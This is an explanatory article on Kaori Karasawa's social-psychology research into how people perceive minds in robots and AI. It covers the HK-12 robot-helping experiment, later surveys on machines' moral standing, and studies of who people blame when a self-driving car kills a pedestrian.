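# Kaori Karasawa on how people perceive minds and moral standing in robots

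## Karasawa's career and her account of how people read minds

Kaori Karasawa (唐沢かおり) is a social psychologist at the University of Tokyo, where she is a professor. She studies how people infer what others think, feel and intend, and how they use those inferences to judge others morally. Much of her work concerns mind perception, which means seeing an entity, such as a colleague, a dog, a company or a machine, as having mental capacities, whether or not it has them. Since the mid-2010s she has extended this research from people to robots and artificial intelligence, leaving aside whether a robot really has a mind. She ran an experiment on helping a robot with Tetsushi Tanibe and Takaaki Hashimoto, and studied with Tanibe whom people blame when a self-driving car crashes. She has also worked with philosophers on free will.

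Karasawa received her doctorate from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1992. The University of Tokyo's staff profile, *教授 唐沢 かおり*, lists her first post at Nagoya Meitoku Junior College, followed by Nihon Fukushi University from 1995 and Nagoya University from 1999. She moved to Tokyo as an associate professor in October 2006 and became a full professor in August 2010. In June 2025 the Japanese Psychological Association approved her appointment as its president. In *理事長挨拶*, her greeting to members, Karasawa (2025) says that the term is two years and that she is still a professor at Tokyo. The association's minutes, *2026年度第1回理事会議事録* (2026), show that she chaired its board on 30 May 2026. She also leads an exploratory project on responsible governance that runs to March 2027. The grant database KAKEN's entry, *責任ある実践知としてのガバナンス構築に関わる萌芽的研究*, lists her partners as the philosopher Takayuki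 Suzuki, the climate scientist Seita Emori and Hashimoto.

### The survey behind the vocabulary

Research on mind perception takes its basic terms from *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, a one-page paper from Harvard by Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007). Researchers had generally assumed that people rank things on a single scale, from less mind to more. Gray, Gray and Wegner tested that assumption with an online survey about thirteen characters. Seven were living humans: a fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a robot designed to interact socially with people.

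A respondent chose one of eighteen mental capacities, such as feeling pain, and compared the characters on it two at a time, making 78 comparisons. Six further surveys asked for personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more. The researchers collected 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people and averaged the ratings for each character. They then examined how the capacities correlated across characters and used factor analysis to look for a small number of dimensions underlying those correlations.

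The analysis found two dimensions. Experience, the perceived capacity to feel, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. Agency, the perceived capacity to plan, intend and act, included self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Experience accounted for 88 per cent of the variance and agency for 8 per cent. Some capacities loaded almost equally on both. Consciousness, for example, had a loading (roughly, a correlation with the dimension) of 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency. Hunger, by contrast, loaded 0.97 on experience and 0.15 on agency, and self-control showed nearly the reverse pattern.

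God scored high on agency and low on experience. The robot Kismet had a very low experience score and a modest agency score, well below an adult human's. The description shown to respondents may have raised its agency score. *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) reproduces this description, in which Kismet perceives people's social signals and responds with gaze, facial expression, posture and babble. This comes close to telling respondents that Kismet can communicate, and communication was one of the seven agency items. Republicans saw less agency in Kismet than Democrats did, but this was one of 23 significant differences among 234 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about a dozen.

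The two dimensions also correlated with different moral judgments. Respondents considered which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death. Their answers correlated 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. Their answers about which character would be more painful to harm correlated 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. Gray and colleagues connected these results with an old distinction between moral agents, who can do right or wrong, and moral patients, who can have right or wrong done to them. They took perceived agency to bring responsibility and perceived experience to bring rights, and with them moral standing, the status of an entity whose treatment matters for its own sake.

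These correlations are tentative evidence because they are based on thirteen characters, a few of them very unusual. The harm question also measures respondents' own reluctance to cause harm, so drawing conclusions about rights from it requires interpretation. Still, if the pattern holds, an entity that people see as they saw Kismet has a weak claim to protection, and any moral role they give it has more to do with blame.

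### From behaviour to verdict

Karasawa used this survey in a book about people, *なぜ心を読みすぎるのか* (Why do we read minds too much?), which the University of Tokyo Press published in July 2017. On 2 June 2018 the ethicist Satoshi Kodama hosted a discussion of the book at Kyoto University. The journal *社会と倫理* (Society and Ethics) then printed three reviews from a philosophical perspective, all titled *唐沢かおり著『なぜ心を読みすぎるのか』*, by Kodama (2018), Kazuya Ibo and Makoto Suzuki (2018). Karasawa (2018) answered them in *書評に対するリプライ*.

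The argument starts from the ordinary fact that people see what others do and ask why. They look for the answer in the other person's thoughts, intentions, emotions, attitudes and personality, which the book calls "mind". Knowing these helps them predict and influence behaviour. The simplest such inference is from an act to a matching trait, such as concluding that a woman must be kind because she helped a colleague with her work.

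Older theories held that inner and outer causes compete, so the more the situation explains an act, the less observers should attribute it to the person's character. Karasawa prefers a newer model by the psychologist Glenn Reeder, in which observers of an intentional act use the situation to infer the motive. Ibo describes one of Reeder's experiments, in which a footballer deliberately trips an opponent. Some participants learned that the opponent had provoked him, others that the opponent was so good that the footballer's team seemed unable to win while that opponent was on the field. Both groups were given an outside cause, but neither discounted the inner one. Ibo suspects that this result depended on which outside causes were chosen. He argues that people would surely have discounted the inner cause if a domineering coach had ordered the foul.

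Karasawa grants part of this, but offers a counter-example from a study in which people judged participants in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, who kept giving electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Given this outside pressure, observers were less ready to infer a wish to hurt, but they still inferred other things about the participants' minds, such as a motive to obey and perhaps a will too weak to resist authority.

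In Karasawa's account, people move from inferring someone's motives to judging that person morally. When someone breaks a promise, observers judge both the act and the person to be bad. Because they are judging what lay behind the act, they give little praise for a good deed done under compulsion and less blame for a bad one. These judgments help them decide whom to approach or avoid, and whether someone deserves help, protection or reproach.

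In her English summary of *Naze Kokoro wo Yomisugirunoka*, written for the University of Tokyo's page on the book, Karasawa gives the example of a man who helps somebody. If you believe he acted out of real goodness, you will think him a good person, praise the act without reservation, feel comfortable in his company and expect kindness from him. If you suspect that he wanted to ingratiate himself or put the other person in his debt, you will think him dishonest and keep your distance, and you may disapprove of the act even though it helped. His behaviour is the same in both cases, and the reactions differ only because of what the observer supposes about his mind, which the observer may have wrong.

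In later chapters, Karasawa discusses what happens when people deny part of someone's mind. Following the psychologist Nick Haslam, she separates two kinds of dehumanization. One is treating people as things, which denies them feeling and desire and supports using them. The other is treating them as animals, which denies them reason and self-control and supports excluding or hurting them. Her sixth chapter introduces agency and experience and considers which grounds moral concern. According to Ibo, she frames this as a contest between Kant's case for reason and Hume's for feeling, and finds that several results in social psychology favour feeling. Suzuki notes that the book reports studies supporting each side.

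Ibo objects to the pairing with philosophers. Kant's respect is owed first to the moral law, and no survey could refute a theory of what morality requires. Hume explained moral judgment through sympathy with feelings that someone actually has, which is different from believing that someone is able to feel. Karasawa says that she never meant to refute Kant. Her answer on Hume, which seems right, is that we have to think something can feel pain before we can sympathize with its pain, and so nobody sympathizes with a desk when something falls on it.

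The book is mostly about how people read other people's minds. It draws on a survey whose thirteen characters included a robot, Kismet, but neither Karasawa's summary nor any of the three reviews mentions a discussion of robots or AI. Suzuki covers the survey's results for God, girls and women, but not for Kismet. A University of Tokyo profile covering 2018 to 2020 describes Karasawa's work with engineers on robots and AI as an extension of the research that went into the book.

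### What "too much" means

The title refers to a family of biases, the central one being correspondence bias, the tendency to attribute behaviour to the person and underrate the situation. Someone who watches the helpful man without considering whether his boss sent him over is reading too much into his mind.

In the book, Karasawa sees a benefit in correcting the bias, since people who take the situation into account treat wrongdoers less harshly and get along better. But she is wary of turning this into advice, and Ibo reports two reasons. First, nobody can tell how far bias has shifted a particular judgment, so nobody knows how much to correct it. Second, biases are rational in their own way, because they let people deal efficiently with a social world too complicated to reason through case by case. She mostly recommends restraint, which means knowing that the biases exist and not assuming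 that judgment would improve if all of them disappeared.

The reviewers thought this too relaxed. Ibo makes the sharper objection, that blame inflated by correspondence bias harms people more than they deserve. We normally permit blame to hurt people because they deserve it, so the excess harm is the same kind of wrong as a wrongful conviction. The problem is most serious in court, where ordinary Japanese citizens help decide criminal cases as lay judges. Ibo proposes giving them a list of situational factors that people tend to overlook. Kodama adds that an intuition may serve us badly now even if it helped our ancestors in small tribal groups.

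Karasawa replied that she had never claimed biases need no correction, and that if readers got that impression, the fault lay first in her writing. She accepts correction where a judgment is plainly wrong, as with prejudice or false convictions, and agrees that "people are built this way" doesn't imply "people should be this way". She is more wary of advice about everyday relationships, where the researcher may simply be pressing her own values on others. She argues against Ibo that more information can make a judgment worse by bringing in irrelevant details and preconceptions.

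That is a fair warning, but it doesn't really count against his proposal. A checklist would direct lay judges to facts that are relevant to the case, without anyone needing to know how biased they were to begin with. Her argument for restraint is much stronger for friendships than for trials.

### Whether the book's view of morality is one-sided

Kodama, who works in the utilitarian tradition, found Karasawa's understanding of morality somewhat skewed. He accepted her broad definition of "morality" as everyday evaluation by standards of good and bad or right and wrong, including manners, which is close to the one in ethics textbooks. His first complaint is that she then writes as if every evaluation were a moral one. People can call an apple good, think highly of a pop idol, or remark that somebody is useful, an example the book discusses, without making a moral evaluation. Philosophers from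 Hobbes to R. M. Hare have tried to say what sets moral evaluations apart, and Kodama thought the book lacked such an account.

Kodama's second complaint is that Karasawa ties the moral assessment of people closely to their motives, which many ethicists consider only one option. John Stuart Mill held that someone who saves a drowning man does what is morally right, whether out of duty or in the hope of payment. Peter Singer cares more about whether a donation does good than whether the donor's motives are pure. Kodama observes that utilitarians, in a sense, advocate not reading minds too much.

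Karasawa largely agrees with the first point. She accepts that not every evaluation is moral, and she left out looks, skill and aptitude partly for lack of space and partly to emphasize the link between mind reading and moral judgment. She would rather ask how an evaluation becomes moral than which evaluations are moral. For example, judging a face seems to have nothing to do with morality unless the judge believes beautiful people are insincere. On the second point, she says utilitarian principles don't fit how people ordinarily judge, although some people lean toward them and some situations encourage them. She adds that psychologists can find out which people and situations these are.

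I think Kodama's complaint about motives is weaker than it first appears. The passage he quotes from Mill also says that motive matters a great deal to the worth of the agent, which is what Karasawa's observers are judging. His complaint does apply when they go from judging the person to judging the deed, as when the suspicious observer disapproves of help that really helped. Karasawa may well be right that people do this. A utilitarian would call it a mistake, and the book gives no grounds for deciding whether it is.

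Suzuki takes the first complaint further, arguing that someone who chooses company for personal advantage needs people who suit him, and that a person with something to hide may well prefer less moral associates. Moral evaluation requires a third party's point of view, and the book doesn't explain how people come to adopt it. Suzuki also questions the last chapter's use of experiments in which a picture of eyes makes people behave better, citing failed replications and meta-analyses that cast doubt on the effect. Karasawa's reply doesn't address this criticism.

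Karasawa's account has difficulty explaining why people treat children and despised outgroups differently. People see members of a despised outgroup much as they see children, as rich in feeling and poor in reason and self-control. Yet they protect children and may attack the outgroup, so the mind they perceive can't fully determine how they treat someone. Karasawa tentatively attributes the difference to group membership. She also raises a possibility that would reverse part of her account. People may first decide whether to protect or exclude someone based on whose side that person is on, and only then perceive a mind that justifies the decision. She left this question to further experiments.

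## An experiment on helping a robot and granting it moral standing

Most people start out believing that a robot feels nothing, so robots are useful for studying whether the perception of a mind comes before the treatment or follows from it. If reading about how someone treats a robot makes people think it can feel more, then treatment can affect how much of a mind they perceive.

### Dyadic completion

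Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013), in *The Harm-Made Mind*, gave participants short stories about victims who seemed to have little or no mind. One was a social robot called George. Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) later reused this story and describe it in detail in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*. Some participants read that George's caretaker, Dr Richardson, frequently oils its circuits, and others read that he frequently stabs a scalpel into its sensors because he envies the robot's creator. Those who read about the stabbing thought George was more capable of feeling pain and had more mind in general. *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*, an account of the research by its publisher, the Association for Psychological Science, lists hunger, self-control and planning for the future among the capacities that participants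 attributed to victims.

The stories about a corpse and about a patient in a vegetative state had similar effects. The result reversed for Sharon, a fully conscious woman. Participants who read that her boss had abused her saw less mind in her than those who read that he had behaved normally. Ward and colleagues concluded that the effect of harm depends on how much mind people already see in the victim.

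Their explanation is that people have a template of a moral act with two parties, an agent who intends something and a patient who feels the result. When people see only one, they supply the other. A stabbing that looks wrong seems to need a victim, so the reader gives George the ability to suffer. Psychologists use the term dyadic completion for this tendency to perceive a mind in whoever receives a good or bad act. *From ethics of care to psychology of care* compares it to Gestalt completion, in which we see a whole figure although parts of it are missing. If the theory is right, kindness should have the same effect as cruelty, except that people would perceive a capacity for pleasure instead of pain. Ward and colleagues had tested only cruelty.

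### The broken household robot

Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017) tested the effects of kindness toward a robot in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*. They used a vignette study, in which participants read a short invented story and answer questions about it. All three developed the idea and the method. Tanibe ran the study, analysed the data and wrote the first draft. Karasawa obtained the funding, provided resources and supervised the work, and she and Hashimoto revised the text.

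The story is about HK-12, a humanlike robot belonging to a relative of the reader. HK-12 cleans, does the washing and plays with the children, and the relative has come to find it precious. One day the reader visits and finds the housework undone and HK-12 moving its hands and arms meaninglessly. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four endings. In two of them, "you" either worry about HK-12 and repair it with a screwdriver, or move it to the next room. In the other two, the relative repairs or moves it while the reader looks on.

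Ward's participants had all been onlookers. Tanibe and colleagues expected a stronger effect in people who imagined helping the robot themselves, because people attend more to thoughts and intentions when judging their own behaviour than when judging someone else's. Being aware of their own kind intention should make them feel more like the agent, and so make the robot seem more like a patient.

The researchers and five undergraduate assistants sent the survey to people they knew. Of the 186 who opened it, 26 did not finish. The researchers excluded another 31, most of whom had answered questions about the story wrongly. That left 129 people, about 32 for each ending, with a median age of 20.

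Before reading the story, participants filled in a questionnaire on psychopathy, here meaning callousness towards other people. After reading it, they rated HK-12 on a seven-point scale for each of the eighteen mental capacities in Gray, Gray and Wegner's survey. Tanibe and colleagues found that the ratings fell into the same two groups as in that survey, experience and agency. Their main measure was a single rating, for the capacity to feel pleasure, which they chose as the counterpart of pain in Ward's study.

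The researchers measured moral standing in two ways. Five statements dealt with HK-12's moral rights, for example that people should treat it with compassion, that it deserves equal treatment with humans, and that throwing it away is morally wrong. Participants also answered two questions about how reluctant they would be to throw HK-12 away while it still worked, and to hit it with a bat.

### What helping changed

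Participants rated repairing HK-12 as morally better (5.36 on a seven-point scale) than moving it (4.16), so the endings differed morally as the researchers intended. The table gives p-values, each the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the endings had the same effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below .05. The interaction column gives the p-value for whether the effect of repairing HK-12 rather than moving it differed between readers who did it themselves and onlookers.

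| Measure | Repairing or moving: reader acts | Repairing or moving: reader looks on | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity for pleasure | .004 | .872 | .035 |
| Experience, all eleven items | .087 | .463 | .075 |
| Moral rights | .039 | .730 | .071 |
| Reluctance to throw it away | .031 | .144 | .010 |
| Reluctance to hit it | not reported | not reported | .786 |

Readers who imagined repairing HK-12 themselves thought it more capable of pleasure than readers who imagined moving it. They also granted it more rights and were more reluctant to throw it away. Onlookers, who imagined watching a relative repair or move HK-12, showed no significant difference on any of these measures. The interaction looks strongest for throwing HK-12 away, but the reported statistics imply that this is partly because onlookers were, if anything, slightly more willing to discard it when the relative repaired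 it than when the relative moved it.

Repairing HK-12 made no difference to how reluctant participants were to hit it. Average reluctance was above five in every group, and the method section describes a six-point scale, so there was little room for it to rise. Tanibe and colleagues observe that most people would not hit anything with a bat. Participants cast as the actor were more reluctant to hit HK-12 than those cast as onlookers, whichever ending they read.

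Psychopathy predicted the pleasure ratings better than the ending (repairing or moving) did. It accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation left after allowing for the other factors, while the ending accounted for about 4 per cent. Participants who scored higher on psychopathy saw less pleasure in HK-12 and granted it fewer rights. An earlier survey had linked psychopathy to seeing less experience in people and animals, but not in robots. Tanibe and colleagues suspected that the survey's ratings of robots had been too low to fall further. They adjusted their own main analyses for psychopathy.

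Tanibe and colleagues also tested whether perceived pleasure explained the rise in moral standing. They used a mediation analysis, which divides the effect of repairing into a part that runs through the pleasure rating and a part that doesn't. The part through pleasure was reliably above zero among readers who acted, both for rights (95 per cent interval 0.09 to 0.66) and for throwing HK-12 away (0.10 to 0.86). They describe the mediation as complete, meaning they found no significant effect of repairing apart from the one through pleasure. They found no mediation among onlookers.

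### Other explanations of the result

The evidence is thin. The main result depends on one item out of eighteen, and the same comparison is only marginally significant on the full experience scale. This isn't a fatal weakness, because the theory singles out pleasure. But the groups were small and the paper reports no preregistration, so chance remains a plausible explanation for the central interaction (p = .035). The participants were also mostly young acquaintances of the research team, who may have been unusually willing to go along with the story. At least they did not know the hypotheses, and each saw only one ending.

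Another problem is that both repairing endings mention worry about HK-12, while neither moving ending does. A reader who accepts that "you worried about HK-12" may conclude that HK-12 can fare well or badly, with no moral template involved. The endings also leave HK-12 in different states, since it presumably works again after the repair and is still broken after the move. Participants may have credited a working robot with more abilities, but that explanation is easier to dismiss because onlookers read about the same repair and showed no such difference.

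Another weakness is that mending a relative's robot also helps the relative. In dyadic completion, people are supposed to infer a patient when a moral act seems to lack one, but here the relative can fill that role. The reader can see the repair as kind without supposing that HK-12 enjoys it. Ward's story had a similar weakness. Dr Richardson stabs George out of envy of its creator, so readers could take the creator for the real victim. Wieringa and colleagues rewrote the story for their second experiment to remove that ambiguity.

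The onlookers' responses are the hardest part of the result for the theory to explain. Dyadic completion concerns what people do when they *see* a moral act, and Ward's onlookers completed the dyad. Tanibe and colleagues suggest that a written story may not be vivid enough for someone with no part in it, and that bad events make a deeper impression than good ones and lead people to look for an intention. Both explanations are plausible, but they came after the result. The paper's title is suitably limited to the claim that we perceive a mind in a robot when *we* help it.

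The mediation analysis has a more general limitation, because the experiment randomized who read about repairing HK-12 but not who saw pleasure in it. Imagining the repair may have made readers feel protective, and that feeling may have raised both the pleasure and rights ratings. Karasawa raised the same possibility about children and outgroups, and the analysis cannot rule it out.

A better test would vary the belief itself, as Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) did in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. In four preregistered experiments with 2,702 participants, they described an AI as autonomous, sentient (able to feel), both or neither. Describing it as sentient raised moral consideration for AI in general more than describing it as autonomous did. So believing that a machine has feelings can raise moral standing, as Tanibe and colleagues proposed, but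 it is still unknown whether this happened with HK-12.

Participants in the Tokyo study also only imagined repairing a robot. Tanibe and colleagues acknowledge that imagined behaviour may differ from real behaviour and call for experiments with actual robots.

### Later experiments on harm and kindness

In *Seeing the mind of robots*, Küster and Swiderska (2020) cite the Tokyo study as early support for the idea that kindness can humanize a robot. Their own experiment used pictures instead of written stories. Each of 253 participants saw one face, either human or robotic, with or without a burn on one side. In the picture, a hand either pointed a taser at the face or offered it a flower.

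The burn made participants see more mind in the face, whether it was human or robotic. The choice of taser or flower did not significantly affect perceived mind, but it did affect dehumanization, which was measured by items such as whether the character was being treated as an object. On a seven-point scale, the robotic face scored about 5.1 with the taser and about 4.0 with the flower.

This result neither confirms nor contradicts the HK-12 experiment. Küster and Swiderska point out that they had no neutral picture in which the hand did nothing, and that dyadic completion predicts that both a kind act and a cruel one should increase perceived mind. Their participants were also onlookers, the group in which Tanibe and colleagues found no effect.

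Wieringa and colleagues tested George again with much larger samples, 429 people in one preregistered experiment and 677 in another. They added a version in which George has no emotional abilities, because Ward's original description said it could detect and show emotions. Harm again increased pain ratings, but the effect was small. In the second experiment, harm raised the average pain rating of the emotional George from 2.14 to 2.73 on a seven-point scale, and that of the unemotional George from 1.34 to 1.57. Describing George as emotional therefore affected the ratings far more than stabbing it did. All four averages are well below the midpoint, so participants mostly still denied that George could feel pain.

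Ward's broader finding was not reproduced, as harm had no detectable overall effect on how much mind participants saw in George. Wieringa and colleagues think two effects cancelled out. Harm made George seem more able to feel pain, which led participants to see more mind in it, but among participants who gave the same pain rating, those who had read about harm saw less mind. They suggest that people may deny a victim's mind to justify the harm, as people do with animals they eat. This explanation could be right, but it is less certain than the absence of an overall effect because it relies on the same kind of mediation analysis as the Tokyo study, with a mediator that the researchers measured but did not control.

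Participants who read about the stabbing judged Dr Richardson far less considerate and helpful in general, and this effect was many times larger than the effect on how much pain they attributed to George. This fits well with Karasawa's account of moral judgment, in which observers use an act to infer the mind of the person who did it. People can condemn cruelty to a robot because of what it suggests about the person, without granting the robot any moral standing.

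For the same reason, when people say a device was mistreated, that is weak evidence that they grant it moral standing. In *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), 72 per cent of observers thought a device had been mistreated when someone behaved aggressively towards it, against 12 per cent when the behaviour was neutral. The devices were a robot, a smart speaker and a tablet, and observers reported mistreatment of the speaker more often than of the robot. One of the study's measures defined mistreatment as damage, insult or belittling, and an object can be damaged without having moral standing.

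### Moral standing for today's robots and chatbots

HK-12 was imaginary, but researchers have since asked people about real machines. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, had 975 American adults rate a selection from 14 AI systems and 12 other entities. They measured moral standing by asking how wrong it would be to harm each entity and how much moral concern it deserved. On a scale from 0 to 100, a rock averaged 12 and an adult human 95. The AI systems all ranked below an ant, with averages from 18 for Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to 36 for Jennie, a robot puppy made for companionship.

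Participants saw even less feeling in these systems. Jennie again scored highest for experience, at only 17, and ChatGPT scored about the same as a rock. Across the AI systems, perceived experience predicted moral standing more than twice as strongly as perceived agency, which is consistent with the link Tanibe and colleagues proposed.

However, some of the moral standing probably has nothing to do with minds. A Tesla self-driving car scored higher than ChatGPT on moral standing, although participants saw no more experience in it. Wrecking a car destroys somebody's property and may endanger people, and either could make harming it seem wrong. The HK-12 questions have the same problem, because throwing away a relative's working robot would be wrong even if everyone agreed that it felt nothing. This matters more for interpreting the overall level of the answers than the difference between endings.

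More advanced machines may not change the average much. Ladak and Caviola (2025), in *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, asked 3,455 participants to imagine future systems indistinguishable from humans in behaviour, appearance and function. On average, participants still rated them about as conscious as an ant. Ratings rose when participants formed an emotional connection with the system during the imagined interaction, which is broadly consistent with the HK-12 result. Ratings also varied widely, with many very low and many very high.

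People are more willing to support rights for machines when a question assumes the feelings or abilities that they doubt today's machines have. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) found that 38 per cent of American adults in 2023 supported legal rights for sentient AI. Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights for advanced AI* reports a September 2025 poll of 353 Americans who had used AI for emotional support. In that poll, 38 per cent favoured limited rights for some very advanced AIs, 8 per cent favoured eventual rights similar to humans', and 34 per cent opposed any legal rights, however capable the system.

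Many people now have the kind of continuing relationship with a machine that the Tokyo participants could only imagine. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University surveyed 1,000 Americans who use chatbots for social or emotional purposes, and found that 31 per cent considered the chatbot a friend and 36 per cent agreed that AI cares about their well-being. In these relationships the machine helps the person, which, according to the dyadic theory, should make it look more like an agent than like something that can be hurt. Other evidence suggests that being helpful still gives a machine some moral protection. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes an experiment with 1,163 participants in which prosocial behaviour was among the features that raised moral consideration for an AI, along with a physical body, autonomous decisions and emotional expression.

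Companies have begun to make rules about the treatment of AI without waiting for agreement on whether it is conscious. In *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, Naaman and Pasquale (2026) note that Anthropic recently banned abusive behaviour towards its Claude models. They see the debate about AI consciousness as a proxy for a larger one over moral and legal protection, and they doubt that any empirical test could settle it without further interpretation. Public opinion can't settle it either. If the HK-12 result holds for real machines, people who look after a machine will tend to see feelings in it whether or not it has any.

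## Surveys on who is responsible when an AI causes harm

When a machine causes harm, the mind people perceive in it may also affect whom they blame. If perceived agency brings blame, as Gray, Gray and Wegner's survey suggested, people might blame a self-driving car for a crash because it watches the road and decides when to brake, and blame its maker less. Tanibe and Karasawa studied whether people do this, because the rules for such accidents will need public acceptance.

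Their surveys separate judgments about what caused an event (causal attribution) from judgments about who should answer for it (responsibility attribution). For example, a burst tyre can cause a crash, but people don't hold the tyre responsible.

### A fatal accident without a driver

For *Responsibility judgments toward traffic accidents by autonomous cars* (2017), Tanibe and Karasawa recruited 51 people with a median age of 25 on a university campus. Participants first answered five questions measuring anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human feelings or intentions to nonhuman things. One question was about whether they sometimes felt that the objects around them had a heart like a person's.

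Everyone then read the same story. U, an office worker, commutes in a car driven entirely by AI. One day a woman is about to cross at a junction with poor visibility, and the car is late to slow down. It brakes hard at almost the same moment U notices her, but cannot stop in time and kills her.

Participants rated how far the AI, the car's maker and the user had each caused the accident, and how responsible each was for it. They also rated four penalties: banning the car from use, halting sales of the model, making the maker pay compensation, and making the user pay it. Tanibe and Karasawa meant the ban as a punishment for the AI. They asked about penalties because it is unclear what it would mean for an AI to take responsibility for a death, since nobody knows what an AI would find painful.

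### How anthropomorphism changed the judgments

Tanibe and Karasawa found that among people low in anthropomorphism, those who saw the AI as more of a cause also held it more responsible, while the two ratings were unrelated among people high in anthropomorphism. This is the reverse of what we would expect if seeing a mind in something leads people to hold it responsible, because the link between the ratings should then be strongest among those who anthropomorphize most.

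Ratings of the maker's responsibility followed the same pattern. People low in anthropomorphism held the maker more responsible the more they thought the AI had caused the accident. People high in anthropomorphism rated the maker's responsibility at about 3 to 4 on the five-point scale even when they did not think the AI was the cause. Ratings of the user's responsibility did not depend on anthropomorphism or on how far participants saw the AI as the cause.

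Tanibe and Karasawa suggest that people low in anthropomorphism treat the car as an ordinary product, so they hold the maker liable if its AI caused the death, as they would for defective brakes. People high in anthropomorphism may see the AI as acting on its own, so that its behaviour at the junction does not reflect the maker's will. They would then blame the maker for its earlier decision to build and sell a machine it could not control. That would explain why the cause of this accident made no difference to them, although the survey did not ask anyone for their reasons.

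Tanibe and Karasawa therefore expect the second way of judging to become the majority view as people get used to thinking of AI as autonomous. The public could then demand that makers answer for accidents that their AI did not cause, or whose cause nobody can establish. They say the law could hardly go that far, but that lawmakers should know the public might want it to.

### Who should be punished

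The table shows how well each rating predicted support for each penalty, with the other ratings held constant. The figures are standardized regression coefficients, where 0 means no relation. One asterisk marks p < .05 and three mark p < .001.

| Predictor | Ban the car | Halt sales of the model | Maker pays | User pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | .242 | .159 | .069 | −.138 |
| AI's responsibility | −.047 | −.073 | −.006 | .041 |
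| Maker's responsibility | .370* | .509*** | .582*** | .109 |
| User's responsibility | .056 | −.064 | −.163 | .696*** |

People who held the maker responsible wanted the maker to pay and sales to stop, and people who held the user responsible wanted the user to pay. The degree to which people held the AI responsible did not predict their support for any of the four penalties. Support for banning the car, which was meant to punish the AI, was associated with holding the maker responsible.

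Tanibe and Karasawa conclude that participants who were asked about the AI's responsibility were judging the maker's. The two ratings followed the same pattern and had a weak positive correlation (r = .27, p = .065). If people saw the AI as a separate party, blaming it more should have meant blaming the maker less.

### Whether "the AI's responsibility" meant the maker's

The correlation gives this conclusion little support. With 51 participants, the true correlation could be from about zero to about .5. Even if it is .27, the two ratings share only about 7 per cent of their variation, which is very little for two measures of the same judgment. The positive result is some evidence against the idea that people shift blame from the maker to the AI, since that would produce a negative correlation.

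Alternatively, some participants may have called the AI responsible only in the loose sense that a storm is responsible for a damaged roof. Responsibility in that sense doesn't call for a penalty, which fits the row of near-zero coefficients. This would also explain why cause and responsibility went together for the AI among the people least inclined to see minds in objects. On this view, participants who rated the AI were repeating their answer about the cause rather than judging the maker.

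The ban is a poor test of whether people want to punish an AI. Tanibe and Karasawa acknowledge that participants may have seen it as another penalty for the maker. It also takes away U's car, and anyone might want to take a car off the road for safety after it has just killed somebody, whoever was to blame. The researchers propose asking about other treatment of machines, such as physically destroying them.

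Another problem is that the survey measured how participants feel about objects in general, not how much mind they saw in this car's AI. Someone can feel that an old teapot has a heart without thinking that a braking system has intentions. The sample of 51 people is also small for showing that a relationship differs between two kinds of people.

Better evidence supports the broader claim that people do not accept AI as a responsible party. Tanibe (2022) reviews this evidence in *人工知能による判断の自動化と道徳的問題* (Automating judgment with AI, and the moral problems). In experiments by other researchers, an AI made racially biased parole decisions, or a robot misjudged a participant's score and reduced the prize. People held these machines somewhat responsible, and far more so than a vending machine, but the average ratings stayed below the midpoint of the scale.

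### Causing a problem and having to solve it

In *The attribution of responsibility to the manufacturer and/or user after an accident* (2021), Tanibe and Karasawa used another story about a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian. They asked about the minds of autonomous machines in particular, which corrected one weakness of the earlier survey. People who saw such machines as having mental capacities such as intention were more likely to see the maker as a cause of the accident. People who saw the AI as a cause also tended to see the maker and the user as causes. Participants evidently thought of the AI as autonomous but not as independent of its maker and user.

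The 2021 study also distinguished being at fault for the accident from having a duty to deal with it. People who attributed the accident to the AI's behaviour tended to find the maker at fault because they also saw the maker as a cause. Once the analysis controlled for seeing the maker as a cause, the link between seeing the AI as a cause and finding the maker at fault fell from .504 to .095, which was not significant. The link between seeing the AI as a cause and believing the maker had a duty to solve the problem fell from .478 to .208 but remained significant. Seeing the maker as a cause therefore only partly explained why people expected it to solve the problem.

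This distinction applies to errors by current AI. As Tanibe emphasizes in his review, a system that learns from data and judges by probability will sometimes be wrong even if its developers made no mistake. There may then be nobody to blame for the error, but somebody still has to compensate the victim and improve the system. If a survey has only one question about responsibility, researchers can't tell which kind a participant has in mind.

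### Whether blame spreads to people who did little

In 2021 Karasawa reported on her grant-funded research on free will from 2016 to 2019. The report, *自由意志信念や認知の社会心理学的帰結*, includes two conclusions about AI. First, ordinary judgments of responsibility and moral standing depend on whether people see an AI as making its own decisions. Beliefs about the algorithm behind those decisions matter more than beliefs about free will. Second, when an AI that cannot take responsibility has an accident, anthropomorphizing it may increase the blame and demands for compensation directed at everyone involved, including those who did little to cause the accident.

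The report gives no sample sizes or statistics for either conclusion and does not identify the experiment behind each one. Its list of outputs includes a 2016 conference presentation by Tanibe and Karasawa, *Autonomous cars and responsibility*, but no journal article on AI and blame, so readers have no published numbers to check the first conclusion against.

The second conclusion, that blame spreads to everyone, goes further than the findings of the two car surveys. In 2017, people high in anthropomorphism held the maker responsible whatever they thought of the AI's part, but anthropomorphism made no difference to how people judged the user. In 2021, people who saw mental capacities in machines also tended to see the maker as a cause, but the published summary mentions no such link for the user. These findings suggest that such people blame the maker.

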